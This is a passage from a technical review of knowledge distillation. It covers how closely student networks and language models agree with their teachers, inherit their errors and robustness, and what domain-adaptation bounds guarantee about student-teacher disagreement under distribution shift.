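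Starting a student near the teacher's final weights requires already having those weights. Starting it from the teacher's initial weights is more practical, but this did not bring its predictions closer to the teacher's. Over ten trials, students with the teacher's initial weights agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students with their own random initial weights. The divergence between the student's and teacher's full sets of probabilities was about 0.84 in both cases. Only the students' internal features moved slightly closer to the teacher's.

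### How much of the agreement comes from the teacher

In the 2026 revision of their study, Mason-Williams and colleagues examine teacher influence using 4,189 trained models, across nine architectures and seven datasets of images, audio and text. Most experiments use self-distillation. Each student starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains on a blend of the true labels and the teacher's soft labels, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 on the soft labels.

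Each group of students is compared with two controls. The independent control has the same starting weights as the teacher but trains only on true labels and sees the training data in a different order. The uniform control trains on equal probabilities instead of the teacher's. Transfer counts as established only if most of the similarity measures improve significantly over both controls.

The table shows student-teacher agreement on test inputs for the first teacher in each set-up. For the uniform control, it shows the result at whichever of the three weights gave the most agreement.

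| Data and network | Independent control | Uniform control | Distilled, $\alpha = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 95.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 81.0% | 84.9% |
| TinyImageNet with augmentation, ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 80.5% | 86.4% |
| Spoken commands, VGGish | 85.6% | 87.5% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 into ResNet-18 | 73.6% | 74.1% | 76.5% |
| Shakespeare text, Nano-GPT | 75.4% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

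In the first two rows, distillation adds almost nothing to agreement with the teacher. The effect on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, is statistically significant but only 0.2 points, and Mason-Williams and colleagues call such transfer marginal. The effect is clearer in the other rows, but even there most of the agreement would have existed without distillation. Shared starting weights may explain part of that baseline agreement. A ResNet-18 student that learned from the ResNet-50 teacher on TinyImageNet couldn't share the teacher's starting weights, and agreement was about 50% with or without distillation. But the student was also a smaller and less accurate network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

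The two TinyImageNet rows for ResNet-50 suggest that a teacher influences its student more when its soft labels differ from the true labels. The plain teacher had 99.98% accuracy on its training images, so its soft labels there were almost identical to the true labels. A second teacher that had memorised the same images would have produced nearly the same labels, and hence nearly the same student. Augmentation prevented this memorisation, and the augmented teacher was right on only 84% of its training images. Its labels there reflected its own errors and uncertainty, and students came to resemble it.

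This also helps reconcile two findings about temperature. Stanton and colleagues found a temperature of 4 useful with ResNet-56 teachers because these teachers are extremely confident on their training images, and the higher temperature brings out small differences in the labels. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that a higher temperature mostly weakened transfer on ImageNet and the Shakespeare text. The text teacher predicted only 72% of its training characters correctly, so its labels already had plenty of detail at temperature 1.

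### Whether students copy errors more readily

The most striking claim by Mason-Williams and colleagues is that students take on their teacher's errors more than its right answers. Separately for the inputs the teacher gets right and those it gets wrong, they take the student's rate of agreement with the teacher and subtract that of the best control:

$$\Delta_{\text{right}} = A_{\text{right}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{right}}(\text{control}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{wrong}} = A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{control})$$

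If $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ is larger, they call the transfer negatively asymmetric. The clearest case was Nano-GPT, a small language model that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time, where the gain was about 10 points on the teacher's errors and just over 2 on its right answers. With the augmented TinyImageNet teacher, the gain on errors was about 12 points, also far above the gain on right answers. They found larger gains on errors wherever transfer was substantial, and also when students learned to match the teacher's internal features instead of its outputs.

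The measure itself could produce such a pattern, because a raw difference in points doesn't account for how often the models would agree without distillation. Two independently trained models already agree on most of the inputs that one of them gets right, because the other usually gets them right too, so distillation can raise agreement only slightly there. On the teacher's errors, an independent model often gives a different answer, so distillation can raise agreement much more.

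For Nano-GPT, the published averages limit how much more often a student could agree with the teacher than the independent control does. The teacher is right on 57.3% of test characters and the control on 57.4%, and they disagree on 24.6%. When they disagree and the teacher is right, the control is wrong. Since the two models are about equally accurate, the control must be right on about as many characters where the teacher is wrong, and those are disagreements too. So at most half of all disagreements, or 12.3% of characters, can fall on the teacher's right answers. A student could therefore improve on the control's agreement by at most 21 percentage points where the teacher is right, while the room for improvement where the teacher is wrong is at least 29 points.

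Suppose the control disagrees with 9% of the teacher's right answers and 46% of its errors, which fits the averages. If distillation then removed 22% of each kind of disagreement, with no preference for errors, the gains would be 2 and 10 points, as observed. At the other limit, the control disagrees with 21% of the right answers and 29% of the errors, so distillation would have removed about a tenth of the first kind of disagreement and a third of the second, which would be a real preference for errors. But that limit requires the two models to choose the same wrong character every time they are both wrong, which seems unlikely with 65 characters to choose from. Distillation therefore quite plausibly reduced both kinds of disagreement by the same proportion in this case, although the averages can't prove it.

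The temperature experiments fit this explanation less well. With a student half as wide as Nano-GPT, the largest gains in agreement at temperature 1 were 6.3 points on errors and 1.9 on right answers. At temperature 4 they were 2.2 and 0.1. The independent control is the same at both temperatures, so a fixed amount of room for gains can't by itself explain why the ratio of error gains to right-answer gains rose from about 3 to about 20. However, students at temperature 4 were also less accurate than the control, and a student that makes more mistakes agrees less on right answers, whichever teacher it had.

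Mason-Williams and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the gradient. At temperature 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's score for class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p^s_k - \big[(1-\alpha)\,y_k + \alpha\,p^t_k\big]$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. Training pulls the student towards the blend in brackets, so any probability that the teacher puts on a wrong class draws the student towards that class, more strongly as $\alpha$ grows. This is correct, but it doesn't show that errors are easier to learn. Where the teacher is right, its label and the true label point to the same class, and a control trained on true labels gets much the same push. Where the teacher is wrong, only the distilled student receives a push towards the error. A comparison with such a control will tend to find the teacher's influence in its mistakes,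 because that is where the teacher and the true labels differ.

Students can copy a specific mistake from their teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained another Nano-GPT teacher on text in which every "the" had become "tha", then counted how often models completed "th" as "tha" on ordinary prompts. The teacher did so 454 times and students with $\alpha = 0.9$ did so 436 times. The independent control averaged 106, presumably because words such as "that" begin the same way. Students with $\alpha = 0.1$ also produced "tha" 106 times. Training on the true labels can therefore prevent a student from picking up the teacher's mistake at all if the teacher has a small enough weight.

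### Students with less data than their teacher

In most of these experiments the student sees all of the teacher's training images. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied this in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* by giving students a fraction of the teacher's training data. They trained the students in pairs that differed only in whether the targets came from the teacher or from the true labels.

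On CIFAR-100 with 10% of the data, the student trained on true labels reached 35.4% accuracy and the distilled one 60.8%. With all the data, the label-trained student reached 74.4% and the distilled student's advantage shrank to 2.1 points. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the true class to all the others and so serves much the same purpose as the uniform control, added about half a point at every dataset size.

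The uniform control's success may depend on the student having every image and true label the teacher had. Such a student can't gain much information from the teacher, so distillation may mostly offer it a general steadying effect. When the student has only a tenth of the images, the teacher's labels carry information drawn from the other nine tenths, which a uniform target can't supply.

Lanzillotta and colleagues measured how much more often the distilled student agreed with the teacher than its label-trained counterpart did. This extra agreement rose with the gain in accuracy across datasets and data fractions, though total agreement never reached 100%. They present this as partly revising the earlier conclusion that fidelity and accuracy need not go together, but the two findings are compatible. A student trained on little data is much worse than its teacher, so copying the teacher more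 closely corrects many mistakes. In self-distillation on the full dataset, closer copying lowered accuracy instead. Stanton and colleagues had already seen fidelity and accuracy rise together when the teacher was an ensemble better than any single student.

In the image experiments of Lanzillotta and colleagues, distilled students also developed internal features more like the teacher's than students trained on labels did. In language models, this similarity was often lower with distillation than without it. Distillation improved performance in both cases, so a student can improve without organising its features as its teacher does.

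### Language models

Agreement on a final answer is weak evidence that a student language model reasons as its teacher does. Ramesh and colleagues therefore measured both answer agreement and reasoning fidelity in students from the Qwen-2.5 and LLaMA-3 families with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They measured reasoning fidelity by comparing the worked solutions of student and teacher using BLEU, a score for how many words and phrases two texts share. A second measure, based on similarity of meaning, gave almost the same ranking.

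Small students agreed with a 14-billion-parameter teacher on up to 94.5% of final answers in MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. Much of this agreement may occur because both models answer correctly. Distilled students had higher reasoning fidelity than students fine-tuned without a teacher. But across students, reasoning fidelity did not correlate significantly with performance on any task, and on GSM8K, a harder set of word problems, the correlation was 0.01.

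Agreement with the teacher on final answers correlated significantly with performance on only two of the six mathematical tasks, and both correlations were negative (−0.63 for MultiArith and −0.37 for SVAMP). "Performance" here appears to mean improvement from distillation, since Ramesh and colleagues report that it falls as models get larger. A student that could already solve the problems would often agree with the teacher and have little left to gain, which would produce a negative correlation even if good students matched their teachers closely.

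The study's better evidence of teacher influence comes from comparing two versions of the same teacher. When the teacher had not been fine-tuned on the relevant kind of task, its students' performance fell by as much as 40%. The students were otherwise the same, so the teacher clearly affected their answers to new questions. Ramesh and colleagues also added random noise to the teacher's scores. Moderate noise did modest harm, but at the highest level a half-billion-parameter student dropped from 55.9% to 5.9% on mathematics. This shows that bad targets can ruin a student's performance. It is weaker evidence that good students depend on the details of their teacher, because heavy noise destroys the right answers as well as those details.

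A student language model can also match its teacher's typical answer but differ in how much its answers vary. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distilled GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. They distinguish variation among one student's answers from differences between separately distilled students. Ideally, each student's answers would vary as much as the teacher's, and the students would not differ from one another.

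Developers often train a student on a single sampled answer per question. In one experiment, Cui and Pei found that students trained this way had a narrower spread of answers than the teacher. The likely reason is that a student that closely fits one sampled answer has no evidence of the other answers the teacher might have given. Single-answer distillation doesn't always narrow the spread, though. In another experiment, 20 students that shared their starting weights and the teacher's answers had a very slightly wider spread than the teacher at every temperature.

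Small random changes to DistilGPT2's weights before distillation made the resulting students less like the teacher and noticeably less like one another, even when the targets were identical. Similar changes had little effect on a small feed-forward network.

Training on more of the teacher's answers per question brought the students' variation closer to the teacher's. Cui and Pei measured how closely the pattern of noise in a student's answers matched the teacher's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.071 with one answer per question, 0.138 with five, and 0.151 for a student fine-tuned directly, without the teacher's answers. On this measure, distillation from one answer made the student less similar to its teacher than direct fine-tuning did, and distillation from five made it nearly as similar as direct fine-tuning did.

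## What domain-adaptation bounds guarantee

Fidelity on held-out inputs is a fair guide to a student's behaviour only if new inputs come from the same distribution. A student distilled on daytime street photographs may later have to classify night scenes. Domain adaptation, a branch of learning theory, covers such cases. Its theorems use a model's error on a labelled source distribution to bound its error on an unlabelled target distribution. In distillation, the source is the distribution of distillation inputs, and the target is the distribution of inputs the student receives in use.

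### The discrepancy between source and target

For two classifiers $f$ and $g$, let $\epsilon_{\text{src}}(f,g)$ be the share of source inputs on which they give different top answers, and $\epsilon_{\text{tgt}}(f,g)$ the same share for target inputs. The discrepancy between the two distributions, for a class $H$ of functions, is

$$d = \sup_{f,g \in H} \big|\epsilon_{\text{src}}(f,g) - \epsilon_{\text{tgt}}(f,g)\big|$$

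$d$ is the largest change in disagreement between source and target, over all pairs of functions in the class. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) uses this convention. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) includes a factor of two in the definition and halves the result in its bound, so published values of $d$ can differ by that factor.

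The discrepancy also measures how well pairs of functions can tell the two distributions apart. A classifier can guess "target" whenever $f$ and $g$ disagree on an input, and "source" otherwise. On an equal mix of source and target inputs, its accuracy is $(1+\Delta)/2$, where $\Delta$ is the disagreement rate on target minus the rate on source, as Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) note in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. With $d = 0.15$, no pair in the class gives more than 57.5% accuracy, not far above chance.

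The value of $d$ therefore depends on the choice of $H$ as well as on the inputs. If $H$ contains only constant functions, $d$ is zero for any two distributions. If $H$ contains every possible function, $d$ becomes the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes both extremes.

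### The bound for a student and its teacher

Suppose the student $s$ and the teacher $t$ both belong to $H$. They are then one of the pairs in the definition of $d$, so

$$\epsilon_{\text{tgt}}(s,t) \le \epsilon_{\text{src}}(s,t) + d$$

Whenever the student is wrong on a target input, either the teacher is wrong there too or the student disagrees with the teacher. Writing $e_{\text{tgt}}$ for the share of target inputs a model gets wrong, this gives

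$$e_{\text{tgt}}(s) \le e_{\text{tgt}}(t) + \epsilon_{\text{src}}(s,t) + d$$

Chuang and colleagues use the same step to estimate a deployed model's error, with a trusted proxy model in place of the teacher.

The usual bound, due to Ben-David and colleagues, has a different form:

$$e_{\text{tgt}}(h) \le e_{\text{src}}(h) + d + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{f \in H}\big[e_{\text{src}}(f) + e_{\text{tgt}}(f)\big]$$

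The extra term $\lambda$ is the best joint error, meaning the lowest combined error that any single function in $H$ achieves on the two distributions. The bound includes it because the true labels might follow different rules on source and target, or a rule that no function in $H$ can express. A teacher's labels raise neither problem. The teacher is a single function that labels both kinds of input and has zero error against its own labels, so the best joint error on those labels is also zero.

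Part of the difficulty remains, because the bound now includes the teacher's true error on target inputs, which someone has to know or assume. If the student is a smaller network than the teacher, $H$ has to include both architectures, which can raise $d$ but not lower it. The alternative is to limit $H$ to the student's architecture and add to the bound the lowest combined disagreement with the teacher that any such student could reach.

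Suppose a student disagrees with its teacher on 2% of source inputs, $d$ is 0.15, and the teacher is wrong on 8% of target inputs. The student then disagrees with the teacher on at most 17% of target inputs and is wrong on at most 25% of them. The bounds also allow the student to make no errors on target inputs, because 17% disagreement leaves room for it to correct all of the teacher's mistakes.

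An example with the same numbers shows that the bound can be reached. Let each input be a single number, and let every function in $H$ output "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and target inputs from 0.15 to 1.15, which makes $d$ exactly 0.15. The teacher's threshold is 0.98. A student with a threshold of 1.15 outputs "no" on every source input, so it disagrees with the teacher on 2% of source inputs and 17% of target inputs. A student with a threshold of 1 matches the first student on every source input but disagrees with the teacher on only 2% of target inputs. If no distillation input fell above 0.98, both students fit the distillation set perfectly. Which one training produces then depends on the student's prior, and the bound is 17% either way.

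### When the bound is empty

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and target inputs between 1 and 2. $H$ contains the functions that output "yes" inside one interval and "no" outside it. One such function outputs "yes" only from 1 to 2, and another only from 5 to 6. They agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so $d = 1$. If a student disagrees with its teacher on 2% of source inputs, the bound on target disagreement is 102%. Disagreement can never exceed 100%, so the bound is uninformative even though the functions in $H$ are simple.

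If the class $H$ is rich, the bound can be nearly as uninformative even when the distributions overlap. If some network in $H$ can tell handwritten digits from photographs of house numbers 99% of the time, pairing it with a constant function yields $d \ge 0.98$. Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability in Deep Learning*, warn that the discrepancy becomes meaningless when the class is too large, as it commonly is for deep networks. They see pretraining on large datasets as a way to shrink the set of functions a network is likely to learn.

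Estimating $d$ is a further problem. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains, unlabelled samples suffice if the class has a finite VC dimension $V$, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Jiang and colleagues give the sampling correction for $m$ inputs from each distribution and a failure probability $\delta$:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

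For $V = 1{,}000$, which is tiny for a modern network, and $\delta = 5\%$, the correction is about 2 with 100,000 inputs from each distribution, which alone makes the bound useless. Reducing the correction to 0.08 takes about 100 million inputs from each.

A stronger theorem couldn't remove this problem without new assumptions. Two target tasks can share the same source data but have opposite correct answers, so no learner that sees only the source can guarantee low error on both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates this result. The same difficulty arises in distillation when two teachers agree on every source input but differ on the target, as in the linear worked example.

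### Density ratios for overlapping inputs

If the distributions overlap, a different argument avoids the function class altogether. Suppose no input is more than $C$ times as likely under the target distribution as under the source distribution. Any set of inputs then makes up at most $C$ times as large a share of the target as of the source, including the set on which student and teacher disagree:

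$$\epsilon_{\text{tgt}}(s,t) \le C\,\epsilon_{\text{src}}(s,t)$$

With $C = 3$, the 2% disagreement in the example can become at most 6% on the target distribution, and the student's target error is at most 14%. These bounds don't depend on the size of the networks. If student and teacher agree on the whole source distribution, they also agree on the whole target distribution.

This requires every possible target input to be possible in the source too. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls such a condition sufficient support, and warns that where the source doesn't cover the target, no one can consistently estimate target error without further assumptions. Adding $\eta$, the share of target inputs whose ratio exceeds $C$, partly repairs the bound, which becomes $C\,\epsilon_{\text{src}}(s,t) + \eta$. In the threshold example, the ratio is 1 wherever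 the distributions overlap, and 15% of target inputs lie outside the source range, so this bound is again 17%.

Ratios can also grow without limit inside the overlap. Theorists have often assumed bounded ratios, and *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) points out that this may fail in practice. Its example is a ratio equal to $x$ for positive $x$, which occurs, for instance, when the source density is $e^{-x}$ and the target density is $xe^{-x}$. No finite $C$ exists in that case, but an average can replace the maximum. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) relaxes the pointwise ratio $r(x)$ by lowering an exponent $q$, and with $q=2$ the disagreement bound becomes

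$$\epsilon_{\text{tgt}}(s,t) \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{src}}[r(x)^2]\;\epsilon_{\text{src}}(s,t)}$$

The average of $r^2$ is 2 in this example, so if the student and teacher disagree on 2% of source inputs, they disagree on at most 20% of target inputs. The true worst case is about 9.8%, which occurs when they disagree on the largest 2% of source inputs.

In text, small differences in word probabilities multiply. If each of 100 words in a prompt is 1.1 times as likely in the target as in the source, given the words before it, the whole prompt is about 13,800 times as likely in the target.

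In *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026) avoid density ratios by assuming more about the functions. In their setting, the teacher is biased, and a developer can check answers only on source prompts. The developer uses those checks to correct the teacher, then uses the corrected teacher to train the student on target prompts. They assume that a single set of weights on known features describes ideal behaviour on both source and target prompts, and that comparisons on source prompts reveal every direction of those weights. This closely resembles the linear case, where a distillation set that spans the whole input space determines every weight. Under these assumptions, they prove that the student converges to the best student its design allows.

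They also construct a case in which copying the uncorrected teacher never produces that best student, even though the teacher outperforms every possible student. But their student trains on target prompts. Only the correction to the teacher has to carry over from source to target.

### Fixing one of the two functions

The discrepancy $d$ allows for the worst pair in the class, although only one teacher is ever involved. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, fix one of the two functions and search over the other. With the teacher fixed, their quantity is

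$$d_t = \sup_{h \in H}\big[\epsilon_{\text{tgt}}(h,t) - \epsilon_{\text{src}}(h,t)\big]$$

It can replace $d$ in the bound for any student in $H$, and it is never larger than $d$.

In the interval example, suppose the teacher answers "yes" from −0.5 to 1.5. A student that answers "yes" only from −0.5 to 0 matches it on every source input and disagrees on half the target inputs. To disagree on more of the target, a student would have to answer "yes" above 1.5 but not just above 1. A single interval that does this can't also cover the source inputs where the teacher says "yes", so source disagreement rises to 50%, which cancels the added target disagreement. So $d_t$ is 0.5 where $d$ was 1, and the bound on target disagreement for a student with 2% source disagreement is 52% instead of 102%.

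Zhang and colleagues also prove a multiclass version that penalises a classifier when the correct class outscores the others by less than a set margin. The best joint error isn't automatically zero in this version, because the teacher incurs a loss on its own labels wherever its top class leads by less than that margin.

Rosenfeld and Garg turned the idea into a practical test of a classifier's true error. They fix the classifier and train a second function, the critic, to agree with it on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. If the critic disagrees only slightly more on target than on source, the classifier's error probably hasn't risen much either. This assumes that the shift increases the true labels' disagreement with the classifier no more than it increases the critic's. For distillation, one would fix the student and make the same assumption about the teacher's labels.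 The critics are linear functions of the network's features or output scores, so the teacher may not belong to their class.

Across 11 image benchmarks, the bound held for every shift when the critic used the full features, but it differed from the true error by 28 percentage points on average. When the critic used only the output scores, the average difference was 15 points and the bound held for 98.9% of shifts. That share fell to 75% for networks trained to represent source and target inputs similarly, because this training hides the differences the critic has to detect. Such bounds can therefore be informative for real networks, but they are not tight.

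### The bound in KD3A

*KD3A* (Feng, You and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound specifically for distillation. Several institutions, such as hospitals, each train a model on data they can't share. The models vote on labels for unlabelled target inputs, and a new model learns from the consensus. Apart from sampling error, the new model's target error is at most the sum of three terms: its disagreement with the consensus, the discrepancy between the distillation inputs and the target inputs, and the smaller of two quantities. The first quantity is the best joint error, and the second is the largest amount by which replacing the true labels with the consensus changes any function's error.

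The distillation inputs here are the target inputs, so the discrepancy is zero. Replacing the true labels with the teachers' consensus labels changes any function's error by at most the share of consensus labels that are wrong. The bound is therefore the student's disagreement with its teachers plus the teachers' own error, which is the earlier bound with $d = 0$. It avoids the problem of domain shift by assuming that distillation takes place on the target domain. The main remaining concern is the quality of the teachers' labels, and it can be serious. On a collection of crude line drawings, the full method reached 16.4% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for a model trained on the true labels.

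### Information-theoretic bounds

Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, compare the whole process that produces a student with the one that produces its teacher. A model's generalisation gap is its average loss on new data minus its loss on its own training set, which for the student carries the teacher's labels. Their upper bound on the student's expected gap is

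$$\text{gen}_S \le \text{gen}_T + \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

Here $\text{gen}_T$ is the teacher's expected gap. $K$ is the KL divergence between two joint distributions, one over the student's training set and the resulting student, the other over the teacher's training set and the resulting teacher. $K$ has one part for the difference between the teacher's labels and the true labels, and another for the difference between the training procedures. Li and He call the part about labels "dataset shift", but new inputs come from the same distribution as the distillation inputs, so the bound doesn't cover a shifted domain.

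The number $\sigma$ limits how widely the teacher's gap varies between runs. It is small if the loss is bounded and the teacher's training is stable, meaning that changing one training example barely changes the loss on any input. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, and changing one of the $n$ training examples changes it by at most $1/n$, then $\sigma$ is $1.5/\sqrt{n}$. If $K$ stays at 10 as $n$ grows, the penalty $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ shrinks, and is about 0.07 at 10,000 examples. If $K$ grows by 0.02 per example, the penalty is 0.3 for any $n$.

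The bound also requires that the student's process never produce a training set or model that the teacher's process couldn't, because otherwise $K$ is infinite. If the true labels are never ambiguous, a single wrong label from the teacher makes $K$ infinite. So does a student design that yields functions the teacher's training would never reach. Li and He keep $K$ finite in their linear example by adding Gaussian noise to both labels and weights.

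They prove a lower bound as well:

$$\text{gen}_S \ge c\,\text{gen}_T - K/\eta$$

The bound holds under a condition that limits how often the teacher's gap falls far below its average, with constants $c$ between 0 and 1 and $\eta$ above 0. A student can therefore have a much smaller gap than a badly overfitted teacher only if $K$ is large. Li and He leave experiments to future work, so the size of $K$ for ordinary networks is unknown.

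### Limits on behaviour and direct measurement

If two teachers in $H$ give identical answers on source inputs, they can differ on at most a share $d$ of target inputs, where $d$ is the discrepancy. Suppose $d = 0.15$, and someone knows that the teacher belongs to $H$ and can search $H$ for a model with the same source answers. Any such model will agree with the teacher on at least 85% of target inputs.

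But the bounds can't explain a student's behaviour where they leave it undetermined. The discrepancy and density-ratio formulas don't include the student's starting weights. Those weights affect the bounds only if $H$ is restricted to the functions that training can reach from them. Finding that set of functions requires analysing the training process, as in the linear case.

The bounds also limit the share of inputs on which a student disagrees with its teacher, but they don't guarantee agreement on any particular input. If one kind of request makes up 0.1% of the target distribution, a student could disagree with its teacher on every such request and still satisfy a 17% limit, or even a 0.1% limit.

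Ordinary domain adaptation needs bounds because the true labels for target inputs are missing. In distillation, the developer can often query the teacher on those inputs instead. Running both models on 10,000 random target inputs gives their rate of disagreement to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence, and requires no true labels or assumptions about a function class. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (Popp, Laube and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of comparison on face photographs, where 96% of the disagreements fell in groups of people absent from the distillation set. A bound is worth computing mainly when the developer has target inputs but can no longer query the teacher, for instance because its provider has withdrawn it.

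## What carries over to shifted domains and to the student's own text

The discrepancy bound is usually too loose to predict how a deep network will behave on a shifted domain, so researchers test students there directly.

### Invariances and shared mistakes in vision

In the colour experiment by Ojha and colleagues, the teacher gave the same answer after recolouring for 92.5% of images. Distillation without any recoloured images closed about half of the gap between the teacher and a student trained without one. The gain was smaller when the teacher was a transformer and the student was a convolutional network, an older design that scans an image with small filters.

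Students also share some of their teacher's weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues altered photographs slightly so that a teacher would misclassify them. Of the images that fooled the teacher, 44.2% also fooled a smaller network trained without it, compared with 48% to 52% for distilled versions of that smaller network. To check whether distillation simply makes a network easier to fool, they tested another teacher's student on images made to fool a third network. Those images fooled distilled and undistilled students about equally often, so the extra errors came from the teacher. Distillation made no clear difference when the teacher was a transformer and the student was a convolutional network.

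Distillation also made the image regions that students relied on more similar to their teacher's. This test had no control teacher, so any good teacher might have had the same effect.

Distillation can raise a student's agreement with its teacher more on shifted domains than on familiar images. On ordinary photographs, an independently trained student agreed with the teacher about 75% of the time, and distillation barely changed that. On versions of the photographs reduced to edges, agreement was 12% without distillation and 30% with the most effective methods. Ojha and colleagues suggest that agreement rose more on the edge images because it had more room to rise.

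They also trained a teacher on greyscale digits, digits with coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, then distilled it using only the greyscale ones. To compare two networks, they measured the overlap between the regions each assigns to a class. On coloured digits, the overlap with the teacher was 0.42 for a student trained alone and 0.67 for a distilled one. On greyscale digits, distillation raised the overlap only from 0.91 to 0.93.

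A linear student trained on greyscale images could not have learned how its teacher responds to colour, because the three colour channels of each image are identical, so the data span contains no differences between them. The deep student probably learned features of shape that work in all three domains. But the gain was measured against a student that had no teacher, and a teacher trained only on greyscale digits might have produced some of it too.

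### Robustness in language models

Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, distilled small language models on four tasks. For each task, they tested the students on familiar data and on two shifted datasets. The students were DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen2.5 models, and each learned from a larger model in its own family.

The table shows some of the DeBERTa results. Scores are accuracy for inference and sentiment, and F1 (overlap with the correct answer) for the other tasks.

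| Task and test data | Standard distillation | With paraphrases | With weighted paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, familiar (MNLI) | 82.0 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| Inference, misleading word overlap (HANS) | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| Questions, familiar (SQuAD v2) | 70.6 | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| Questions, from web searches (Natural Questions) | 28.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Names, familiar (CoNLL-2003) | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
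| Names, new and unusual (WNUT-17) | 47.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 |
| Sentiment, familiar (SST-2) | 92.7 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Sentiment, business reviews (Yelp) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 91.4 |

Under standard distillation, the student's performance hardly changed between film reviews and business reviews, but fell by more than 40 points on questions from web searches. On HANS, where paired sentences share words but one doesn't imply the other, it did little better than guessing. Reversing the KL divergence, reweighting the classes in the loss or matching the teacher's internal layers didn't consistently help.

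Kannangara and Dutta's own method adds paraphrases of each distillation input, which change the wording or style but keep the same correct answer. It gives less weight to inputs on which the teacher's answer changes between paraphrases, since the teacher may be relying on superficial cues there. The method scored best in 15 of 16 shifted tests. On question answering, it beat standard distillation by an average of 14.9 points on shifted data, but the paraphrases alone account for 14.5 of those points. On inference, they account for 2.6 of 4.3 points. So most of the improvement came from covering more inputs, and it came with a drop of about 19 points on the familiar questions.

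Kannangara and Dutta say that the gap between teacher and student widens under domain shift, but they report no teacher scores and no scores for students trained without a teacher. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the drop in the students' scores arose because the teacher lacked robustness and how much because the students failed to inherit the robustness it had.

### Perplexity on unfamiliar text

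Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, studied distillation during pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. Their main measure was perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

where $P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. If it gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity on the two is 4. Perplexity compares the student with real text, so it measures accuracy and not fidelity.

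Lu and Liu's main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages. They paired it with 24 teachers of four sizes, each trained on between 10 and 300 billion tokens from the same collection. They trained the student to match both the teacher's probabilities and the actual next tokens, and tried six weightings of the two for each teacher. The baseline was the same student, trained on the same text in the same order without a teacher. They measured perplexity on new pages from the collection and on 11 other sets of text, including code, court cases and biomedical questions.

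Distillation lowered perplexity by up to 8.9% on the other texts and by up to 4.3% on the familiar kind. These figures use whichever mixture did best on each type of test, which slightly overstates the benefit of distillation. With one mixture per teacher, the largest reductions were 7.7% and 4.3%.

Some students improved on out-of-domain text while getting worse on in-domain text. A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher, trained on as much text as its student, made the student 0.3% worse in-domain and 1.6% better out-of-domain. An 8-billion-parameter student with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher got 1.9% worse in-domain and 3.4% better out-of-domain.

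These gains could come from what the teacher knows or from regularisation, the general steadying effect of soft labels. When students trained only on the teacher's probabilities, with everything else fixed, their results on unfamiliar text ranged from 146.5% worse than the baseline to 7.3% better, depending on the teacher. But the teachers also differ in how soft their labels are, so this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

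The results on code suggest that regularisation plays a part. The 0.7-billion-parameter teacher had a perplexity of 30.6 on a large set of code, much worse than the baseline student's 20.8, yet the student distilled from it reached 19.4. It seems unlikely that this teacher had much to teach about code, although even a poor teacher can be right about some tokens that the student gets wrong. A teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed also helped, by 1.0% in-domain and 3.5% out-of-domain.

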